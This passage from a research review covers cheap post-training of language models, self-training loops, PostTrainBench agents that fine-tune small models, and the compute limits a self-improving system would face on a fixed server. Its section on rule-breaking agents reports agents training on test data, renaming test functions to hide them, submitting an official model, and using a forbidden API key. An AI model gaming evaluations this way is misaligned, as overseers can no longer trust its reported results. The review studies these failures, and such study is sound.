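| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, although it affected only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, but this matches the average only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches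 new kinds of steps.

Control experiments support the idea that the vectors represent meaningful steps. Choosing the category at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to 20–28%, and steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did with no steering.

Still, choosing when to use a skill can carry a lot of information. Picking one of 15 categories at 60 places in a 500-token answer can pass about 230 bits from the trained model to the base model, more than TinyLoRA's 13 numbers hold in total. General-purpose vectors are unlikely to convey the answer itself, but knowing when to check or change course may be a large part of solving a hard problem. On MATH500, steering left 14 points of ORZ-32B's advantage unexplained, which could reflect new skills or imperfect steering. Venhoff and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the distilled models' low recovery might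 come from limits in how they trained the vectors.

### Random changes to the weights

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested random weight changes in place of directed training. The method made up to 5,000 copies of a model, added random noise to the weights of each, and scored the copies on a small set of problems. The 50 best copies then answered the test questions by majority vote. Across models of up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat GRPO and similar methods given the same training compute, although in the main comparison the GRPO models gave only one answer per question.

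Selecting 50 randomly altered copies of a model out of 5,000 conveys about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. If so little information is enough to improve the model, useful changes must be common near the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improve a task's score rises with model size. Most of the improved copies were specialists that did better on one task and worse on others, and Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of these experts. Models without pretraining gained almost nothing, and very small pretrained ones gained little.

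Part of these experts' improvement was in how they formatted answers. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, corrected formatting accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the final 86.7%, and correct answers to problems the model had previously got wrong accounted for 12.3.

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then got similar ones without touching the weights. They gave each copy a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, added to its scores for the next token, and kept the same selection and vote. They also tried a plain majority vote over ordinary samples. The table gives results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in percent, with 50 votes everywhere except in the first column of scores:

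| Benchmark | One answer | Random weight changes | Random token preferences | Ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |

For this model, voting over varied answers explains most of the improvement. Selection helps more when a model is weak. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, ordinary voting peaked at 34.3%, while selected weight changes reached 37.4%. Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure may still exist around the pretrained weights, particularly in models with more than 7 billion weights, the largest size in their language experiments. But the thicket results can now be explained without that structure. They are better evidence that correct answers are already common among a model's samples than that many expert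 models lie close to its weights.

### From a small change to a latent ability

TinyLoRA's 26 bytes can't store a collection of theorems or worked solutions, so any such knowledge the trained model uses must come from the frozen weights.

This argument works only because the directions of change were fixed without reference to the training problems. Otherwise, the number of trained values would mean very little, because someone could take the entire difference between an untrained network and a finished model, multiply it by a single number, and "train" the network by changing that number from 0 to 1.

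A large weight change doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability. Full fine-tuning changes far more of the model than a rank-1 adapter but gets the same score. Supervised training changes most of the weights, even though much of what a model learns from a thousand examples seems to be a way of working rather than a new ability.

A tiny change can start a process that produces results that weren't stored anywhere. For example, a program that lists prime numbers up to 100 needs only a few more digits in its limit to list them up to a trillion. Neither the original program nor the edit contains those additional primes, so the program has to calculate them, which takes far longer than making the edit.

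A language model does part of its calculation in the text it writes. Morris and colleagues suggest that TinyLoRA may mostly teach the model to write longer answers, and learning to do that could take very little information. Budget forcing, which only makes a model keep thinking, raised the s1 model's AIME score without changing its weights. If a small adjustment made a model check each step and fix most of its mistakes, the model could use methods it already knew to finish long tasks that it had almost never completed before.

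The size of the weight change is therefore good evidence of where a model's knowledge came from, but not of which problems it could solve before training. Only the second question requires repeated sampling, and Morris and colleagues report ordinary accuracy. They also tested only mathematics, where Qwen models are unusually well prepared.

A stricter test would use TinyLoRA on a task that requires a skill the experimenters know the model lacks, such as combining invented string functions or building Manufactoria factories. If changing 13 numbers were enough there too, then even a skill the model had never shown would take very little information to start. If the model needed millions, the size of the smallest sufficient change could roughly measure how much training has to add.

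## Self-training loops and AI agents that run the training

In nearly every run described so far, people chose the problems, supplied the answers or tests, and decided when to stop. A system that improved itself would have to take over at least some of this work. In a self-training loop, a model produces the data or rewards it is then trained on. Other projects give the work to an AI agent, which writes and runs the training code for a different, usually much smaller model.

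### The gap between generating and checking

A model that learns only from its own output receives no new facts. It can still improve if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them, as a person may be able to check a finished sudoku but not solve one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into something measurable. In their loop, a model writes many answers, judges them itself, and then trains on the ones it approved. If $J(f)$ is the average score of model $f$, and $f[w_g]$ stands for its answers after a verifier $g$ has filtered them, the generation-verification gap is

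$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. When checking its work, it approves 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the kept answers are correct, a gap of 17 points over its original accuracy. If it approved right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and training on the kept answers would teach it nothing about correctness.

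Because scores after training can mislead, Song and colleagues measured the gap directly. In their experiments, two models gained more in the first round than the gap allowed, and the excess came from learning to put answers where the grading program looked for them.

The study tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained, using 128 answers to each question and one judgement per answer. On mathematics, the smallest models mostly had no positive gap, even though they got some answers right. With the more stable checking methods, models pretrained with more compute could capture a larger share of the possible improvement. Combining checks also helped. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model had a gap of 5.3 points with one method and 2.8 with another, but 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

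Filtering barely helped on some tasks. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed its score by less than a point, because a model that doesn't know a date can't check it either. The smaller Qwen2 models also had essentially no gap on 4 × 4 sudokus, which is more surprising because checking one takes only a few simple comparisons. The 72-billion-weight model solved 8.8% of them and had a gap of 17 points. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked sudoku. If so, a model's ability to judge answers also depends on its pretraining data.

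### Why the loop stops after a few rounds

In the example above, filtering doubles the odds of a correct answer, from 2:3 to 4:3. If the model's mistakes in checking were random, each further round would double the odds again, taking accuracy from 57% to 73% and then 84%. With enough rounds, it could reach almost 100%.

Song and colleagues ran such a loop on grade-school word problems with four Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. When the 7-billion-weight model instead checked answers only by labelling them correct or incorrect, the gap closed in one round. They report the same levelling off on the harder MATH problems.

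The checking errors therefore can't have been random. A model that tends to accept a particular wrong answer will accept it round after round, and each acceptance makes that answer more likely. Song and colleagues also found that pass@k rose with training at small $k$ and fell at large $k$, which they attribute to models failing to recognise rare correct answers. A rare answer that the filter rejects soon disappears from the samples, and later rounds can't bring it back.

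### When agreement is the reward

Instead of grading its answers one by one, a model can sample many attempts at a problem and treat the most common answer as correct, because that answer is right more often than a single attempt is. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems, and every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1. Each step used a new vote, so the answers treated as correct changed as the model did.

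At its best, the trained model roughly doubled the starting model's average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With two of the three training collections, it matched the peak reached by training on the true answers. With the third, DAPO's 17,398 competition problems, its final performance was about 75% of that reached with true answers. The method used no more computing than ordinary reinforcement learning.

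Accuracy in the DAPO run then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, or 200,000 to 300,000 attempts, and collapsed, while training on true answers continued to bring slow gains. As accuracy fell, the model's reward for agreement jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Always giving the same answer produces perfect agreement, which is what the training rewarded. Training for more than two passes over the MATH problems led to the same collapse.

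*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, training on the majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Before training, eight attempts have a 94% chance of including a correct one. Training on the vote drives that chance to 0. If the percentages were reversed, the same training would drive the model's accuracy on the question to 100%.

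This proof leaves out the effect of training the same weights on many questions. Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on the test questions, without their answers, and its majority-vote score improved. If training had only made the model's most common answer to each question more common, that score would have stayed the same. Training on some questions must have changed which answer was most common on others. The shared weights can help in this way, but they also make the collapse possible, since one answer can spread to every question.

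The early gains should be read with some caution because all the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues raised the same model's scores with a coin-toss reward, so part of the improvement may have occurred even if the votes were uninformative. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* gives stronger evidence for the collapse, because remembered test questions can't explain it. The paper's simplest remedy is to test the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and stop training when the score peaks. This works, but it makes the loop depend on an outside check again.

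Researchers still disagree about when training without reference answers works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The paper lists some studies that report gains and others in which such training collapsed, strengthened the model's existing preferences or let a wrong majority answer displace correct ones.

### Loops that write their own problems

Voting replaces the answer key, but someone still has to supply the questions. In two projects from 2025, the model wrote the questions too. The projects used different methods to decide whether an answer was correct.

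In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both propose and solve small programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one from the others. Running the program in Python checks the answer. As a proposer, the model gets a higher reward for harder tasks, but none for tasks it always or never solves. This keeps the tasks at a difficulty that gives reinforcement learning a signal.

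A 7-billion-weight Qwen coding model trained this way gained about 10 points on average across programming and mathematics tests, with no human-written training problems. The gain was about 6 points for a 3-billion-weight model and 13 for a 14-billion-weight one, but only about 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the 7-billion-weight model's improvement was in mathematics, which this training didn't include. That could be transfer from programming, or it could be partly because almost any training easily raises Qwen models' mathematics scores.

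*R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and gets the highest reward when the Solver's answers are split about evenly. The Solver then trains on the majority answer, with no Python program to check it. Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on general reasoning.

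Over the same rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. This is hard to avoid by design, because the Challenger looks for questions on which the Solver is least consistent, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. In Absolute Zero, the proposer can still stop producing useful tasks, but Python does the grading, so its quality doesn't fall as the tasks get harder.

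### Keeping an outside check

A loop can also take its problems and answers from people and produce only the reasoning itself. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, designed such a loop to get around the exploration limit on problems where every attempt fails. They call it SEPO. For each problem:

- the model makes ordinary attempts without help;
- a second copy, whose weights slowly follow the first, sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it;
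- with that reasoning in view, the second copy predicts each next token of the first copy's attempts, and training moves the first copy towards those predictions.

The first copy thus gets guidance on every token, in place of one verdict per attempt. The table shows the best scores Qwen3-8B reached on undergraduate-level science questions within one hour and ten hours of training, in percent:

| Subject | Before | GRPO, 1 hour | SEPO, 1 hour | GRPO, 10 hours | SEPO, 10 hours |
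|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.5 | 48.0 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 82.9 |
| Biology | 30.5 | 30.5 | 55.1 | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| Physics | 58.6 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Materials | 59.8 | 70.9 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

In chemistry, SEPO scored about as high after one hour as GRPO did after ten. After ten hours, GRPO had nearly caught up in the other three subjects, so SEPO's main benefit was speed. These are peak scores on the test questions, so they slightly overstate every method's performance. When Shi and colleagues replaced the model's own reasoning with solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, the ten-hour scores were lower in all four subjects. They argue that a model learns from reasoning more easily when the text resembles its own.

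SEPO has the same kind of limit as the loop in *Mind the Gap*. Shi and colleagues show that accuracy rises as long as the copy that sees the answer is sufficiently better than the copy that doesn't. Improvement stops once seeing the answer adds too little to outweigh the errors made in training. This should happen later than it does in training without answers, because a correct answer rules out the confident mistakes that lead a vote to the wrong answer.

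An open research problem has no known answer, but attempts at it can sometimes be scored. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model on one such problem at a time. The model proposes a solution, usually as a program, and a checker scores it, for instance by how tight a mathematical bound it gives or how fast a piece of code runs. Training then changes the model's weights, and promising solutions become starting points for further attempts.

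Unlike ordinary RLVR, TTT-Discover is designed to find one record-setting solution, however bad its other attempts are. It therefore gives exponentially more weight to attempts with higher rewards. If the weight is $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is the reward, an attempt that scores 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one that scores 0.5.

With GPT-OSS-120B, the team improved the best known bound on a combinatorial problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The team also produced GPU code that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars. The model is unlikely to have recalled these solutions, since nobody had published them. But the altered model has no further use once it has found a solution. Training for the next problem starts again from the original weights, so success on one problem doesn't make the system better at the next.

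### Giving an agent ten hours and one GPU

The loops above supply data and rewards automatically, but a person still wrote the algorithm and chose its settings. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do that work. The agents could run commands, edit files and search the web.

The agent receives a model that has only been pretrained, a target test, one Nvidia H100 GPU and ten hours to hand in a trained model. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested method. The four models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The seven tests cover mathematics (AIME 2025 and GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), science questions (GPQA), creative writing, health advice, and function calling, where a model has to write a request to an outside program with exactly the right arguments. Pairing each model with each test gives 28 combinations.

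The agent is not allowed to train on the test questions, change the grading code or submit a different model. Another language model then reviews the agent's work, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score.

In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The model initially scored 0% on a sample of 20 problems. The agent found a public set of programming examples, filtered out likely copies of test problems, and started training on 203,178 examples. That run timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With under four hours left, the agent cut the set to 20,000 examples and added a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7%. A final run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent.

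In this run, the agent also repeatedly scored its model on 150 of the 164 problems in HumanEval. The rules allow this, but choosing between versions of a model by their test scores inflates the final score somewhat.

### What the scores measure

The table gives percentages from the March 2026 edition, averaged over the four models. The agents shown had three runs at each combination.

| | Weighted average | Function calling | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA | Health | Writing | AIME 2025 |
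|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Untrained, with few-shot prompts | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 52.5 | 55.9 | 30.2 | 23.7 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 62.8 | 45.5 | 40.2 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
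| Official post-trained versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 70.2 | 29.2 |

The best agent tripled the untrained models' score, but that starting score was artificially low. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, but the untrained models got 8.5% because they often didn't produce a readable answer. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt and leaving out the chat template raised the average to 18.1% without any training, only 5.1 points below Claude Opus 4.6.

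Function calling accounts for that entire lead. The average gives more weight to tests on which official post-training brought smaller gains, so function calling has a weight of only about 7.5%, but the jump from 1.7% to 75.9% still contributes 5.5 points. On the other six tests combined, the best agent did slightly worse than a better prompt. Function calling is also the test on which a strict output format matters most, and the few-shot prompts didn't help with it, so the agents were best at teaching small models a format.

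Rank and colleagues expect agents to get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, since training a model to follow instructions and format its answers is a standard procedure with many public examples. They think approaching the official versions will take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. In March the agents rarely tried these, and all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always GRPO after a supervised stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents spent most of their effort cleaning data and adjusting settings, often through several versions of one script.

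Scores improved with more time, up to a point. After one hour, the agents scored 10 to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Many agents stopped early, some after two or three hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often used less than ten. Scores also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% with an open-source alternative.

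Renting the GPU cost up to $30 per combination, or up to $840 for all 28. Fees for the agents' own models ranged from under $35 to about $910 for a full run.

### Narrow wins over official models

In three cases, an agent's model beat the original developer's released version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. SmolLM3-3B reached 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. On GPQA, an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31% for Google's version.

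Rank and colleagues call the GPQA difference substantial, but on 448 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily explain it. The function-calling wins are too large to be explained by chance. They took about ten GPU-hours, whereas official post-training takes thousands. But Google and Hugging Face were training general assistants, while the agents were training models for one test. A fair comparison would also count what the specialised models lost in conversation, safety and other languages.

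There is another reason to doubt the 89% result. The function-calling questions are available online in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them in runs with three of the four small models, apparently because of that label. Flagged runs are given the untrained model's score, so the 89% should come from a run that passed the check. Still, the agent averaged only 30.8% on function calling, and the spread between runs was larger than that average, so the 89% was far from typical.

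### Agents that broke the rules

Most agents wrote in their working notes that they must not train on test data, but several did so anyway. Rank and colleagues audited a newer group of agents and recorded 23 violations by five of them.

The crudest method was to train on the test itself. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the whole GPQA set ten times and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 placed test problems among supposedly synthetic examples, and in one case changed only the function names, by adding "_custom" to them. It also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training data to match them. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen model after several failed attempts at training.

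In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early on that it wasn't allowed to use an OpenAI access key to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after a series of failures, it used the key to do so. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was no longer in the model's context. If so, the violation was more a loss of information than deliberate disobedience, but the same failure would be more likely in a longer project.

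Opus 4.6 had 12 of the 23 violations, and Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking. The evidence for that link is thin. Opus 4.6 had 84 runs, three times as many as Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5, so the raw counts exaggerate its share. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second on the benchmark, had no violations.

The violations matter for self-improvement because they are shortcuts that an optimiser finds when raising the score is easier than improving the ability. The model in the voting experiment raised its score by always giving the same answer, and these agents raised theirs by using the test file. A person reading the outputs would notice random text followed by the same answer, but renamed functions in a set of 30,000 examples are much harder to spot. A language model audited the agents, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some violations and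 wrongly flagged others.

### Later scores and a harder test

Agents have improved quickly on this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% within about half a year. In the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores 27.9%, while the official models are still at 51.1%.

Scores from future editions may not be comparable with these, because Rank and colleagues plan to replace tests that become too easy and to bring in newer small models. Either change would also shift the reference scores of the untrained and official models, so an agent's score is best compared with the reference scores from the same edition. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page takes its results from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

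Some recent work aims to improve how agents organise the job. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems. DataMaster keeps a tree of the datasets an agent has tried and a record of what worked, and AutoTrainess splits the work into planning, data preparation, training and evaluation, with fixed rules for each. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares its system with such frameworks and with general coding agents running on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the original seven tests and four small models. If better organisation raises the score, part of the agents' earlier weakness was in managing a ten-hour project rather than in knowledge of machine learning.

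An agent can score well on PostTrainBench without ever using reinforcement learning. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes reinforcement learning harder to avoid. Its six tasks range from training on fixed data to training in which the model must act in an environment and learn from the results. The best result was on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where an agent raised its model's success rate from 5.97% to 93.28%. It trained the model first on supervised examples and then with GRPO on fresh attempts at the game. On DeepSearchQA, a test of searching for information, the gain was 2.75 points, which is within the noise.

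With the same surrounding software, one model driving the agent produced almost no improvement on ALFWorld, an interactive task, while another produced a 78-point improvement. The larger gain shows that an agent can build a working reinforcement learning system. But ALFWorld was the only one of the six tasks on which reinforcement learning gave the best final model. Supervised training gave better results on the other five within the fixed budget, which suggests that an agent often gains more by using it instead.

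### Training a small model is not self-improvement

In PostTrainBench, the agent and the model it trains are different systems. Claude Opus 4.6 may make Gemma-3-4B much better at function calling, but Claude Opus 4.6 does not change. For this to become a self-improvement loop, the trained model would have to become the next agent and be better at training models. None of the seven tests measures that skill.

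RSI-Dojo comes closer to this. It generates many post-training tasks and records how agents carry them out, so that a model can be trained on the records and acquire the skill in its weights. A full loop would still need the improved model to produce a better successor, and that successor to do the same.

The agent also has advantages that it would lose if it trained itself. It is far more capable than its student, and the web is full of examples written by models stronger than a 4-billion-weight one. The official versions show that much higher scores are possible, and the methods behind such models are widely published. A frontier agent training itself would have no stronger teacher and no proof that known methods could produce a better version of it. It would also need far more than one GPU, because the weights of a trillion-weight model alone take up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes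 each, 25 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100, and training needs more.

Song and colleagues provide some direct evidence on the teacher's advantage, because they had models check one another as well as themselves. The gap grew when the checker was stronger and shrank when the model being checked was stronger, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect. A frontier agent grading a 4-billion-weight model is therefore in the easiest position, but its checking becomes less useful as the student improves.

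## What a system on fixed hardware could gain

A server with eight Nvidia H100s can't hold a trillion-weight model in memory, but it can hold and train many smaller ones. Suppose an AI system has such a server to itself for a year and can't add to it. Each chip can do about $9.89\times10^{14}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. If the system puts 40% of that capacity to use, its total for the year is

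$$8 \times (9.89\times10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is about 1/200 of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so the system could not pretrain a model of that kind in the same way. Even 40% utilization is generous. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining in its cost estimates for AI developers, and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning (RL), because generating text uses the chips less efficiently than training does. At the RL rates, a year of only RL would provide about 1 × 10²² to 5 × 10²² FLOP. The year would cost about $105,000 to $210,000 at the rental prices Epoch AI assumes, which are $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

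Eight GPUs provide 70,080 GPU-hours in a year, enough for about 10,000 runs the size of s1, one of the low-budget training runs of 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest runs in the table. It studies how RL gains grow with compute and introduces a recipe called ScaleRL.

| Run | GPU-hours | Runs per year on eight GPUs |
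|---|---|---|
| s1 fine-tuning | 7 | 10,000 |
| One PostTrainBench attempt | 10 | 7,000 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 3,900 | 18 |
| One ScaleRL comparison run | 16,000 | 4 |
| R1-Zero, RL stage | 100,000 | 0.7 |
| Longest ScaleRL run | 100,000 | 0.7 |

The ScaleRL runs used GB200s, which are faster than H100s, so those rows overstate what the server could do. The s1 row leaves out generating the teacher's traces and all testing. Repeating the s1 run 10,000 times separately would only produce 10,000 similar models, so later runs have to build on earlier ones for the total gain to be large.

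### What the system must already have

The system needs weights it can train. If it runs on a model that a company offers only as an online service, it can't change that model, but it could train an open one as a replacement.

Memory limits the size of the model. Eight 80-gigabyte GPUs hold 640 gigabytes, enough for 320 billion weights at two bytes each with no room left. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the training program also stores gradients and running averages. That lowers the limit to about 40 billion weights, so a model the size of s1 just fits. With LoRA the system could train a considerably larger model, but R1-Zero's 671 billion weights would still take 1,342 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

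It also needs a verifier that stays reliable as the model improves. Without one, a training loop can reward the model for giving the same answer to every question, as happened in the voting experiment.

Finally, the GPUs that train the model also have to run it while it plans, writes code and does whatever work it was built for. If that takes three quarters of the year, the system can do 2,500 training runs the size of s1 in that year instead of 10,000.

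### The argument for large gains

A system that meets these conditions could take its model far beyond its starting point on a small server if two more things are true. The first is that the model has abilities it seldom shows, and cheap training can make them reliable. The second is that the improved model is better at choosing data, writing problems and running experiments, so it finds each gain more easily than the last and the gains compound. If only the first is true, the system improves once and then stalls.

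### How much unused ability is left

Most of the gains from low-budget training in 2025 were in models with little or no earlier RL on reasoning tasks. In the single-problem experiments, the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained far more than Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. If a system starts today with a good open model, the developer has probably already made the easy gains.

OpenAI ran a well-funded test of fine-tuning in 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, so testing only the released version may underestimate the harm it could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in two hazardous fields, biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's own RL software and assumed an attacker with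 at least a million dollars to spend on computing. At Epoch AI's prices, a million dollars would rent the eight-GPU server for roughly five to ten years.

The fine-tuned model's scores rose substantially on several biology tests, mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse the web. In cybersecurity, the model hadn't been refusing before fine-tuning, browsing seldom helped, and any improvement was within the margin of error. Overall, the fine-tuned model remained below o3, an OpenAI model released earlier that year. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field, OpenAI's label for models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

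Wallace and colleagues had not expected dramatic changes, since gpt-oss had already undergone extensive RL on a broad range of tasks. Most of its failures in cybersecurity came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, and training in one field did little to improve them. Their pass@k curve suggests that the model still had some unused ability. By extrapolation, it would solve three quarters of the hardest security exercises if it had several hundred attempts at each, but training did not make those rare successes reliable.

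This is good evidence against assuming that a heavily trained model has as much left to draw out as Qwen2.5 had, but it comes from one model and a fairly small set of training tasks. The security tests also allowed 12 attempts per exercise, which can hide gains in first-attempt reliability, the main benefit of cheap training. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement, the remaining category in OpenAI's risk framework. They judged the model far from a high level there and thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to raise it much.

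Heavily trained models can still improve. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that larger RL budgets were producing major capability gains. How far a small server could improve such a model depends on how much compute each further gain requires.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on that question, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights and mathematics problems. They found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

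$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate and $R_C$ is the rate after an amount of computing $C$. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that gives half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, and $B$ is 2, close to the value for ScaleRL. The model reaches 45% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 54% with twice as much computing, 58% with four times as much, and 59.7% with ten times as much.

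A system with little computing power could use the curve to forecast how a run will turn out and drop an unpromising one early. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is irregular, and the server would need about eight days to get through those. Many of the cheap runs of 2025 ended long before the predictable part of the curve.

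The ceiling is specific to a model and a set of problems, and better methods can raise it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts and larger batches also raised it, but they slowed early progress, which is a drawback on a small budget. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth as much RL computing. A system with spare memory may therefore gain more from a larger model with less training.

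The S-shape isn't fully settled. Cheng, Huang and colleagues derived two approximations, an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). How well they predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord estimated the returns to RL from charts OpenAI had published for its o1 and o3 models. Letting a model generate 100 times as much text raised its score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. The same rise from RL took about 10,000 times as much training, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. On fixed hardware, ten times as much training takes ten times as long. At that rate, a model that scores 20% after one day of training would reach 35% after ten days, 50% after 100 days and 65% after almost three years.

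This rule comes mainly from one company's charts for one competition, and Ord treats the straight line as the middle of a longer S-curve. Still, it gives a rough idea of what another year of training could add to a model that has already had a lot. If the developer spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL, a full year on the server would increase that compute by 70%, worth about 3.5 points. If the developer spent a million, the increase would be 7%, worth less than half a point. A system could gain much more on tasks the developer never trained for, because it would start near the bottom of the curve.

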